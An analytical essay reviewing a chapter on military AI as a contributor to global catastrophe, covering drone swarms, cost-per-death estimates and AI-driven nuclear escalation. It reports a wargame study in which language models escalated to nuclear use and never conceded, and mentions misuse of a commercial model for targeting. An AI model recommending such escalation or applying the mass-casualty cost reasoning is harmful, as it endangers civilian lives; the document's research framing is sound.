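# Military AI as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk: the Argument of Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke

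## What does the chapter ask, and what does it count as a global catastrophe?

Researchers on global catastrophic risk study dangers that could bring death and destruction to much of the world at once. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) gathered 25 experts on dangers ranging from nuclear war and biological weapons to global warming and general artificial intelligence. Military AI means any military use of AI, from supply-route planning to weapons that choose their own targets. It overlaps with several of those subjects, but for a long time researchers did not treat it as part of any of them.

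In 2022 three researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took it up directly in a preprint. Matthijs Maas has a doctorate in law and works on AI governance and arms control, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci had spent six years in nuclear policy, and Di Cooke works on technology policy. The final text, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, came out in August 2023 as a chapter of the book *The Era of Global Risk*.

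Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke ask whether military use of current or near-future AI could cause or contribute to a global catastrophe. They are concerned about swarms of autonomous weapons but think these are unlikely to kill on that scale by themselves in the near term. They worry much more about the use of AI in, around or against nuclear forces, because it could make nuclear war more likely.

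Lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate with one another, so nobody has to steer each one. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus through which a state orders nuclear strikes, carries them out and prevents unauthorised ones. Maas and colleagues define NC3 broadly to include analysts, decision-makers and operators as well as radars and communication links. Under this definition, an AI system with no connection to launch controls still affects NC3 if it misleads the officer who reads the warning screen.

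Militaries have used automation since at least the Second World War, when homing torpedoes steered themselves towards the sound of ships. Dozens of countries have for years protected naval vessels with anti-missile guns that can fire on their own. During the first Gulf War, the US military planned its logistics with a program called DART, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that this one application had paid back thirty years of investment in AI. In 2017, the researchers Boulanin and Verbruggen counted 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without a human operator.

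Maas and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to military AI as a possible source of global catastrophe. People who worried about AI and catastrophe mostly thought about future systems, above all artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans in many or all domains. They also tended to imagine it coming out of civilian laboratories. Other researchers studied weapons and other older technologies for lessons about future AI, such as whether scientists can keep dangerous findings secret, whether states can agree on arms control, and how governments competed over cryptography or aerospace. They overlooked the military AI that already exists. Participants in the debate over "killer robots" mostly asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war or respect human dignity, and seldom asked how many people such weapons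 could kill.

Since the question concerns existing and near-term systems, the authors had to judge how advanced those systems were. They expected military AI to look "relatively mundane" for at least a few years, with the emphasis on logistics, training and maintenance. The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026 was very different. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that the AI helped to find and choose the targets. The evidence from Ukraine is weaker. The authors had noted reports of drones there that were capable of full autonomy, but could not tell whether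 anyone had used them that way. A Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, called the dangers of semi-autonomous warfare familiar, which suggests experience with such weapons but is little evidence about full autonomy. The authors also thought that the need for computing hardware and expertise might slow the spread of military AI, yet an Iran-linked adversary used Anthropic's commercial model Claude when it tried to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The vagueness of "a few years" from 2022 excuses some of this, but the forecast still gave a poor picture of where armed forces would soon be using AI. The authors were more accurate in predicting that even if progress stalled, existing abilities such as image recognition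 could be enough to disrupt warfare.

### The bar of one million deaths

None of this makes military AI a global catastrophe under the chapter's demanding definition: an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people over anything from minutes to several years, in at least several regions of the world. Writers on other risks can often leave the threshold vague, because the disasters they have in mind would kill hundreds of millions and meet any definition. The threshold matters for weapons because an attack might plausibly kill some hundreds of thousands of people and then stop, which would count as a global catastrophe under some definitions but not others.

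Maas and colleagues based their threshold of one million deaths on a range given by Bostrom and Cirkovic. In that scheme, a disaster that kills 10,000 people, such as a major earthquake, might not qualify as a global catastrophe. One that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of economic damage would qualify, even if some region escaped unscathed. Maas and colleagues say their threshold lies in the middle of this range, which is only loosely true because the arithmetic midpoint is about five million and the geometric midpoint is about 316,000. They also drop the economic test, so a war that killed 900,000 people and did 10 trillion dollars of damage would be a global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic but not under the chapter's definition.

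Maas and colleagues' judgment that autonomous weapons are "unlikely" to cause a global catastrophe rests partly on evidence about drones, but it also depends heavily on how many deaths count as a global catastrophe. They cite an estimate that a small state could kill as many as 100,000 people with a swarm of small armed drones. They also cite the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people. If the threshold is 100,000 deaths, one successful attack on that scale would reach it. Reaching one million would take ten such attacks, and reaching 10 million would take a hundred, at which point Maas and colleagues' doubts about the cost and supply of drones look close to decisive.

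But lowering the number alone would not be enough, because a swarm that killed 100,000 people in one city would still have struck only one region. Oddly, the same condition means that a government that killed two million of its own citizens with autonomous weapons would not have caused a global catastrophe. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke list genocide and mass internal repression among the cases that need more research, but they do not explain how these would fit their definition.

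### Nuclear war and the dispute over soot

Nuclear war meets all three thresholds, according to the Cold War estimates that Maas and colleagues collect. US plans of 1955 would have killed an estimated 60 million people in the Soviet Union. The 1962 plan, which assumed the use of the entire US arsenal, would have killed 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later recalled projections that a US first strike would kill up to 600 million people worldwide, including fallout victims in neutral and even allied countries.

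Those plans are old, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that many older studies assumed far larger exchanges than present stockpiles allow. It adds that a state would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. But even a tenth of the lowest figure is six million deaths, which is still above the threshold. In the announcement of a Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon estimates that explosions in populated areas could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

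Nuclear winter would raise the totals further. If the heat of burning cities carries enough soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, the soot can block sunlight for years. The surface then cools, rainfall drops, and harvests fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Carl Sagan brought this theory to the public in 1983. Maas and colleagues cite later work by Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, who argued that 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple world agriculture. They also cite a 2013 estimate that a limited war could put two billion people at risk of starvation. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and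 Russia.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke briefly acknowledge dissent from all this, but the dispute is serious. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have generally expected severe climatic disruption, while critics at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, think it improbable. Researchers largely agree that a great mass of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but they dispute how much would get there. Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped the weapons scientists' judgement. That may be true, but it would not settle how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

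Congress had asked the National Academies to review the question, and the committee published its findings in June 2025. It traced the effects of detonation through fire, soot and climate to crops and societies, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step. Some of the worst uncertainty comes early, because researchers have poor data on how much combustible material a modern city holds, do not understand well how rubble burns, and cannot say how much soot rain would remove. Most models of rising smoke also lack the necessary moisture and cloud physics. The committee set out four scenarios for future work, three with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and one with a single detonation, but it ran no models itself and gave no death tolls for them. Its brief did not cover fallout.

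The National Academies therefore supports neither camp. Its committee recommended that US agencies organise systematic comparisons between models, but according to Toon, no federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026. The next large assessment will come from a United Nations panel of 21 scientists, who are to report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

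The dispute over nuclear winter affects the argument about military AI mainly in the case of smaller wars. A large war between the United States and Russia would kill far more than a million people across several regions even without a nuclear winter. A war between India and Pakistan could kill well over a million people with blast and fire, but all of them would be in South Asia, so under the chapter's definition it would become a global catastrophe only if the deaths spread to other regions. Soot could cause deaths elsewhere, and so could disrupted trade. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that even a "limited" exchange could send food prices soaring and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion. The definition doesn't specify whether a famine that began with a broken supply chain would be "directly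 connected" to the war.

Other harms would plainly fall outside the chapter's definition because they would kill too few people, too slowly. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), climate modellers assume that an India-Pakistan war puts five million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer. They estimate roughly 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 excess deaths over the following century.

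### Why "contributor"

The word "contributor" in the title reflects the main comparison, between AI weapons that cause a catastrophe by themselves and AI that contributes to a nuclear one. A swarm of AI weapons would have to do the killing itself. States built nuclear weapons decades ago, so AI need only make their use more likely.

Expected deaths are the probability of a war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and that AI raised the yearly chance of such a war by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, about as many as the hypothetical swarm attack on a city. The AI system could raise the risk without firing anything, for example by shortening the time for a decision or making a false alarm look credible.

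This is a good reason to study nuclear forces more closely than drones, but Maas and colleagues do not estimate how much AI raises the chance of nuclear war. They concede that even the background chance is extremely uncertain, because there has never been an all-out nuclear war to extrapolate from.

The comparison is also uneven. The authors judge swarms "in isolation", by whether the drones themselves could kill a million people, but they judge AI around nuclear forces by whether it makes existing weapons more likely to go off. Autonomous systems look more dangerous by the second test. One of the authors' examples is a naval drone that tracks nuclear-armed submarines. Even unarmed, such a drone could tempt its owner to strike first or frighten the other side into doing so. The more reassuring conclusion about autonomous weapons therefore covers only the deaths those weapons could cause directly.

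## Could swarms of autonomous weapons kill a million people?

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists use palm-sized drones to attack a university campus. The film made people think about how many deaths such weapons could cause. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke consider that question for attacks by terrorist groups and by states.

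The autonomous weapons they could cite were much more modest than those in the film. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without a human operator. In May 2021 the Israeli military used a swarm in Gaza to locate, identify and strike targets. In an American experiment, 103 small Perdix drones coordinated with one another after a plane released them.

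Kallenborn notes in a study for the US Air Force that this kind of coordination distinguishes a swarm from other groups of drones. But coordination probably affects the number of deaths less than autonomy does, because an attacker whose drones find their own victims doesn't need a pilot for each drone.

### Terrorist attacks

A terrorist group could acquire drones or take over someone else's fleet through a cyberattack. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that larger and larger swarms will become feasible as drones get cheaper. Maas and colleagues accept that a group might cause mass casualties this way, but they doubt that it could do so on a global scale or prepare such a large attack without anyone noticing.

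The record so far supports them. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (Turchin, 2018) describes an attack on a Russian base in Syria with 31 homemade drones, which cost about $200 each and did millions of dollars in damage. Killing a million people would take tens of thousands of times as many drones. Attackers could hack existing drones instead of building their own, and states now own far more than they did in 2018. But human pilots still fly most small attack drones one at a time, so a hacker could not easily seize a whole fleet at once.

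Drones could also kill indirectly by damaging infrastructure. Armed groups in the Yemen conflict had already hit oil pipelines and airports, and Maas and colleagues list other targets whose loss could do harm far away, including shipping canals, internet connection points and nuclear power plants. They also include future projects to cool the climate, because temperatures could rebound disastrously if an attack interrupted one. But they point out that none of these attacks seems to require autonomous weapons, and they doubt that the deaths would reach a million. Their first point is stronger, because a group that could hit a canal with an autonomous drone could probably hit it with a piloted one. The death toll is harder to judge, because most victims would die of shortages or contamination, and Maas and colleagues do not estimate how many.

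### State attacks

Anthony Aguirre made the case for worrying about small autonomous drones in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths with very little support from others. Small autonomous drones meet this definition because software does the work of soldiers, whereas the number of deaths caused by guns and tanks rises roughly with the number of people who operate them. States would find it easier than other groups to produce drones in large numbers because they have factories and armies.

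Aguirre also thinks leaders would be more willing to use swarms than nuclear weapons. Swarms could attack some groups and spare others, which might ease an attacker's conscience, and they would leave the territory fit to occupy.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021, Kallenborn compared swarms with the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but thought swarms were unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, however, he argues that armed autonomous swarms can exceed "any arbitrary threshold for mass casualties". Both claims can be true if a swarm can grow without limit, so whether swarms could kill a million people depends largely on how many drones a state could build and use.

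Turchin thinks that drones could become a global catastrophic risk only under four conditions. Artificial general intelligence would have to arrive late, since it would otherwise be the greater danger. Drones would have to become extremely cheap, defences would have to lag behind, and armed forces would have to adopt swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians. Even then, he puts the chance of drones alone causing human extinction at around 1%. He finds it much more plausible that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. He and Denkenberger predict that autonomous weapons are more likely to cause widespread instability than global destruction.

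### What a million deaths would cost

Aguirre assumes that mass production could bring the price of a small armed drone down to $100. If half the drones kill someone, each death costs $200. Aguirre doubles this to allow for delivery, bringing it to $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues repeat the calculation but call the victims "casualties", a word that normally includes the wounded.

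Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke do not extend this calculation to their own threshold of a million deaths. At Aguirre's rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. This estimate assumes that the last drone is as likely to kill as the first, although people would take shelter and defenders would adapt. It also assumes that every drone starts within range of a victim, and that ten attacks spread over several regions cost only ten times as much to organise as one.

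Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's price with estimates for nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and a B-52H bomber, which carries 20 of them, costs $42 million, so one bomb and its share of the aircraft cost $7 million. If that bomb killed 100,000 people, each death would cost $70. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs $48.5 million, or about $160 a death if each warhead killed the same number. Estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million, or $180 to $530 a death, not counting the missile.

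Maas and colleagues conclude from such figures that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so". This is fair if the comparison is between one more bomb and one more swarm. But a state with no nuclear weapons would first have to spend billions developing them and find fissile material, as Aguirre and the chapter both recognise. $400 million is also a small sum for many defence ministries, so cost would not be a barrier to a state if Aguirre's assumptions were right.

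Maas and colleagues also cite Turchin's suggestion that a drone would have to cost less than $1, but this limit has very little bearing on a catastrophe of the size their chapter considers, because Turchin was working out how to kill everyone on Earth. He assumed that the population was about 10 billion and that a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, which leaves $10 a person even if no drone fails. For a million victims, the same budget allows $100,000 each. With Aguirre's allowances for failure and delivery, a single drone could cost $25,000.

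### Could a state build enough drones?

Maas and colleagues made a better argument from the limited supply of drones. They cited a 2019 estimate by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would purchase about 2,000 attack drones and more than 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. Maas and colleagues conceded that an attack on a globally catastrophic scale could become possible if all those civilian supply chains switched to weapons. But they took the small military market as a sign that it would be hard to obtain enough weapons in the next decade or so. They also did not expect insect-sized drones to remove this difficulty, since machines that small have too little power, range and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance.

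They also considered several ways they might be wrong. One drone could carry a weapon that kills dozens or thousands of people, though the supply of that weapon would then become the limit. A state preparing to fight an equally strong enemy might build far more drones, and in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Better manufacturing might also lower prices.

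Drone production has risen enormously. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). But six weeks earlier, a senior defence ministry official had put the figure at four million a year (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). The two men may have been counting different things.

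A later estimate is closer to Zelensky's. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026), the soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov puts this year's output at eight to nine million FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. His figure excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. At the end of 2023, Zelensky announced a plan to produce about one million drones.

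The Ukrainian General Staff says Russia plans to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, three million more than it made last year. All of these figures come from Ukrainians, who have an interest in persuading allies to send more help. But even at four million a year, Ukraine could build Aguirre's two million drones in six months, and at 10 million a year it could build them in about ten weeks. China and the United States have much larger economies than either country and could presumably build more.

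The Janes estimate probably referred to larger aircraft than these small drones, so long-range drones make a fairer comparison. Ukraine produces about 300 of them a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At that rate, it makes more in a week than Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years. The size of the peacetime market was a poor guide to how many drones a country could build once it needed them to survive. Other forecasts have been far too high. In 2018 Turchin cited a projection that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021, more than thirteen times the number that Maas and colleagues report for the year before.

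### The sum with battlefield figures

Aguirre assumed a 50% success rate, and the battlefield evidence is poor. According to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, 75% of drones never reach their targets, but the essay gives no source for this. It prices a small explosive drone at $500, and a module that lets a drone pursue a target after losing contact with its pilot at about $500 more. The table shows Aguirre's calculation redone with these numbers, keeping the doubling for delivery.

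| Assumptions | Price of a drone | Drones that kill someone | Drones for a million deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's original | $100 | 50% | 2 million | $400 million |
| Lower success rate | $100 | 25% | 4 million | $800 million |
| Wartime price | $500 | 25% | 4 million | $4 billion |
| Wartime price with targeting module | $1,000 | 25% | 4 million | $8 billion |
| The same, with one death per hundred drones | $1,000 | 1% | 100 million | $200 billion |

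A drone that reaches its target does not always kill someone, so the table includes the last row. Ukraine and Russia together expect to make about 15 million FPV drones this year. If a quarter of them each killed one person, nearly four million people would die in a year, far more than have died in the whole war. Pilots aim many drones at vehicles and equipment, and may need several for one target. One death per hundred drones is only an illustration, but it would mean 150,000 deaths a year, which is at least believable for a war of this size.

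At that rate a million deaths would cost twice as much as Turchin thought any superpower would pay. An attack on a city would probably cost less, at least at first, because most civilians, unlike soldiers at the front, don't expect drones. But people learn to adapt to them. Firsov says that Russian assault groups have shrunk from 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war to just two to four now, which he attributes to the number of drones.

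### What still stands in the way

Most of these millions of drones are not autonomous weapons in the chapter's sense. According to *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, a human usually pilots them by radio or fibre-optic cable, and AI takes over at most for the final approach. I don't see this as a reason to expect that pilots will remain necessary for long.

Armies need them mainly to tell friend from enemy, and an attacker who did not care whom the drones killed would not need to do that. The essay concludes that ethics and other military priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does.

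Range is a harder obstacle to overcome. Turchin wrote in 2018 that small battery-powered drones could travel only one or two kilometres. Drones on fibre-optic cables now reach about 40 kilometres, but an attacker would still have to bring them close to their victims. At 300 a day, Ukraine would need 18 years to build two million long-range drones, and more than five years at the planned rate of 1,000 a day. An attacker might need fewer long-range drones because they can carry larger warheads. But explosives would then become the limit, as Maas and colleagues pointed out.

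Because the drones have a short range, an attacker would have to move millions of them into several regions of the world, either secretly or by force. Aguirre's doubling of the price is a round number that isn't based on any estimate of that task. A critic commenting beneath Aguirre's essay argued that even a few hundred thousand drones would be a major industrial undertaking, beyond any terrorist group. The critic added that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and that the rest would soon take cover.

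People disagree more about defences. Turchin expects them to stay expensive and lag behind the drones, whereas Aguirre's critic expects defensive drones to improve as fast as attacking ones. The most important defence in Ukraine has been radio jamming, which cuts a drone off from its pilot and would do little against one that needs no pilot. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* adds that nets and other defences can protect particular sites but would struggle to cover a city. If that is right, defences will become less of a barrier to mass killing as autonomy spreads.

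Maas and colleagues also argue that states already have weapons at least as destructive as swarms, and would therefore treat swarms as an addition to their existing deterrents. This is convincing for the nuclear powers, but much less so for a hostile state that has drone factories and no nuclear weapons. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* identifies such states as the ones with the most to gain. Even they would need a reason to kill a million people across several regions, and would have to expect retaliation.

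The chapter's definition also allows the deaths to build up over several years, so drones could kill a million people without any sudden attack on a city. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* attributes 80% of the casualties in Ukraine to drone strikes. In a long war across several regions, a similar share could amount to a million deaths. It would be hard to tell how many of those people would have died anyway, since armies without drones would have used more artillery. But this kind of war, which is close to the one Turchin had in mind, requires far fewer new developments than a worldwide surprise attack.

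### Other weapons of mass destruction, and mass repression

Maas and colleagues leave two cases open. One is the use of drones to deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have examined. The number of drones would then no longer limit the number of deaths, because the agent would do the killing. Maas and colleagues think a global catastrophe might still be unlikely, but say this depends on the agent's potency and that the research is very preliminary. Aguirre's critic replies that drones are not unique in this respect, because missiles and bombers can deliver the same weapons. That is a good answer for states, but terrorist groups seldom have missiles or bombers.

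The other case is a government that uses autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide. Most of the barriers to an attack abroad would be far lower at home, because the government would already control the territory, its victims would have few defences, and it could continue for years. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that weapons which select people by perceived ethnicity, gender or religious dress could increase the risk of ethnic cleansing and genocide.

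Such a government would also need fewer people willing to kill. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on civilians, and Aguirre argues that a weapon that cannot disobey would remove this check on atrocities. The government could kill a million of its own citizens with far fewer than two million drones if it used each one repeatedly.

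## How could AI make nuclear war more likely?

People worried about computers in nuclear forces long before modern AI. In the late 1980s, the American computer scientist Alan Borning questioned whether computers could do the jobs nuclear planners were giving them, and the Soviet scholar Boris Raushenbakh warned of a "computer war". Maas and colleagues return to this concern and ask how AI could help start a nuclear war.

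They take their escalation routes from James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy. Escalation is intentional when a state knowingly takes the step for strategic gain, for instance because AI has located so many of an enemy's missiles that a first strike looks winnable. Johnson calls all other escalation unintentional and divides it into three types:

- Inadvertent escalation happens when a government acts on wrong information, as it would if it launched missiles because software had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.
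- Catalytic escalation happens when a third party provokes the war, for example by hacking one country's warning system so that it blames another country.
- Accidental escalation happens without a deliberate and properly informed decision, because people, machines and organisations fail together. A faulty alarm might reach a crew whose training discourages questions.

These types overlap. If a leader launches because of a false alarm, the escalation is inadvertent because the leader acted on wrong information, and accidental because the decision was not properly informed. The distinction between deliberate and unintended war matters more, because more accurate sensors could help prevent an unintended war but make a deliberate first strike more tempting.

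### Automated launch and targeting

The most direct danger is that a state lets AI authorise a launch, or choose the targets once a human has ordered one. The Soviet Union came close to automating the launch. Late in the Cold War it built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system that officers could switch on during a crisis. If Perimeter's sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with only a few human operators involved. Nobody outside Russia has definitive evidence that it is still in use.

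The rationale for such a system is that leaders have less reason to launch hastily on an uncertain warning if retaliation is certain even after they are dead. The ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

Maas and colleagues fear that automation would lead to false alarms and accidental escalation. They draw on the theory of normal accidents, which holds that in a complex system with tightly coupled parts, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Adding a safety device may not help, because the device can fail too and makes the system harder to understand. The device can also lead people to trust its output over their own judgement or other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Nuclear forces had many close calls during the Cold War even though their designers were careful.

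The chapter acknowledges that few states seem interested in automating launches. Two American commentators called for a US Dead Hand in 2019, but Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected AI in nuclear command that same year. There may also be too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train an AI system for automated targeting. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, which is why Presidents Biden and Xi agreed so easily that humans should keep it.

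But a government might want to automate if it thought its enemies doubted its resolve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. Also, a promise that humans will decide whether to launch might not cover the choice of targets, which could determine how many people die.

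### Decisions under pressure

AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think, which makes inadvertent and accidental escalation more likely. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that a state which launches on warning, before enemy missiles land, may already have only minutes to decide. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators that AI would "enable and accelerate" decisions while remaining subordinate to humans. Other nuclear powers also present AI as a way to help people decide faster, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

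The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that hurried commanders could consider only the options an algorithm gives them. Maas and colleagues add that a government may rush its decisions if it believes its enemy's AI can plan a strike in seconds, even if no such AI exists.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents,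 the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had chosen it knew about the change.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulated accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

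GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, its median peak in open-ended games was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline it was 900, above the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes.

This seems to support the chapter's worry about haste, but Payne's deadlines marked the end of the game, when a loss became permanent, and did not give the models less time to think. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details. The models also had reasons to be aggressive, because every game had a winner and some scenarios warned a leader that the opportunity might not come again.

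No humans played these games for comparison. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Neither result shows what a president would do with a model's advice. Payne also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are most useful as a warning about testing, because a model that seems cautious in one scenario may recommend escalation in another.

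### Systems around nuclear command

AI can affect nuclear decisions without being part of NC3. Maas and colleagues cite Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae's concern about the peripheral systems that NC3 relies on. These could include electricity grids, computers that provide intelligence, and platforms that transport or guard warheads. An error in one of these systems could spread and cause inadvertent or accidental escalation.

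According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and a huge number of other networks and sensors feed or could feed into them. He fears that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they are told. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for a non-nuclear purpose. The summary could then become part of a broader assessment that nuclear planners rely on without knowing that a language model contributed to it.

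In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon has made some progress, such as using AI in NC3 cybersecurity, but that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat". The Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Arms Control Association gives a more alarming account, saying that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems. For the United States, Scharre and Depp's account is more specific and probably more reliable. But it is only partly reassuring, because AI used in neighbouring systems, including those for intelligence analysis and planning, could give nuclear commanders false information.

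Shanahan, whose 2019 refusal the chapter cites as evidence that the United States would keep a human in the loop, now puts more emphasis on this danger than on automated launches. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, Shanahan (2026) said that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, shapes what commanders believe and increasingly acts on people's behalf, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons. He still supports human control, but a human in the loop gives much less protection if AI has supplied most of what that person knows.

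The first principle listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control would mean if leaders had to rely on AI to keep up with events.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) uses an example from conventional warfare to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. During the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Nuclear commanders would have even less time to check the intelligence.

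### False information

Leaders also learn about a crisis from news reports, social media and other governments, and AI makes it easier to spread false information through all of these. Shanahan suggests that an adversary could use fake recordings of political or military leaders, or disinformation meant to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of an attack. If a third country did this to get two others to fight, it would be catalytic escalation. Maas and colleagues also worry that societies that cannot agree on what is true will find it harder to coordinate a way out of a crisis.

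There is little evidence that AI-generated disinformation would make nuclear war more likely. Shanahan and the chapter describe plausible scenarios but no case in which it changed a nuclear decision. Governments can also use their own satellites, radars and direct contacts to check a video. Disinformation would be most dangerous if they had no time to check, or if it confirmed something they already feared.

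### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

An attacker could use AI to break into NC3 systems even if those systems contain no AI. The attack might disable a warning system or, in the worst case, lead to an unauthorised launch. It could also cause escalation by mistake, because victims often cannot tell quickly who attacked them or why. If a country uses the same systems for conventional and nuclear forces, an attack on its conventional forces could look like an attempt to disarm it. This confusion is less likely for Britain, because its NC3 systems do not support conventional operations.

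All of Johnson's routes are possible here. A state might deliberately attack NC3 before a first strike, a third party might try to provoke a war, or a government might misread an intrusion. Maas and colleagues did not know whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. If it did, states would have a stronger incentive to attack first.

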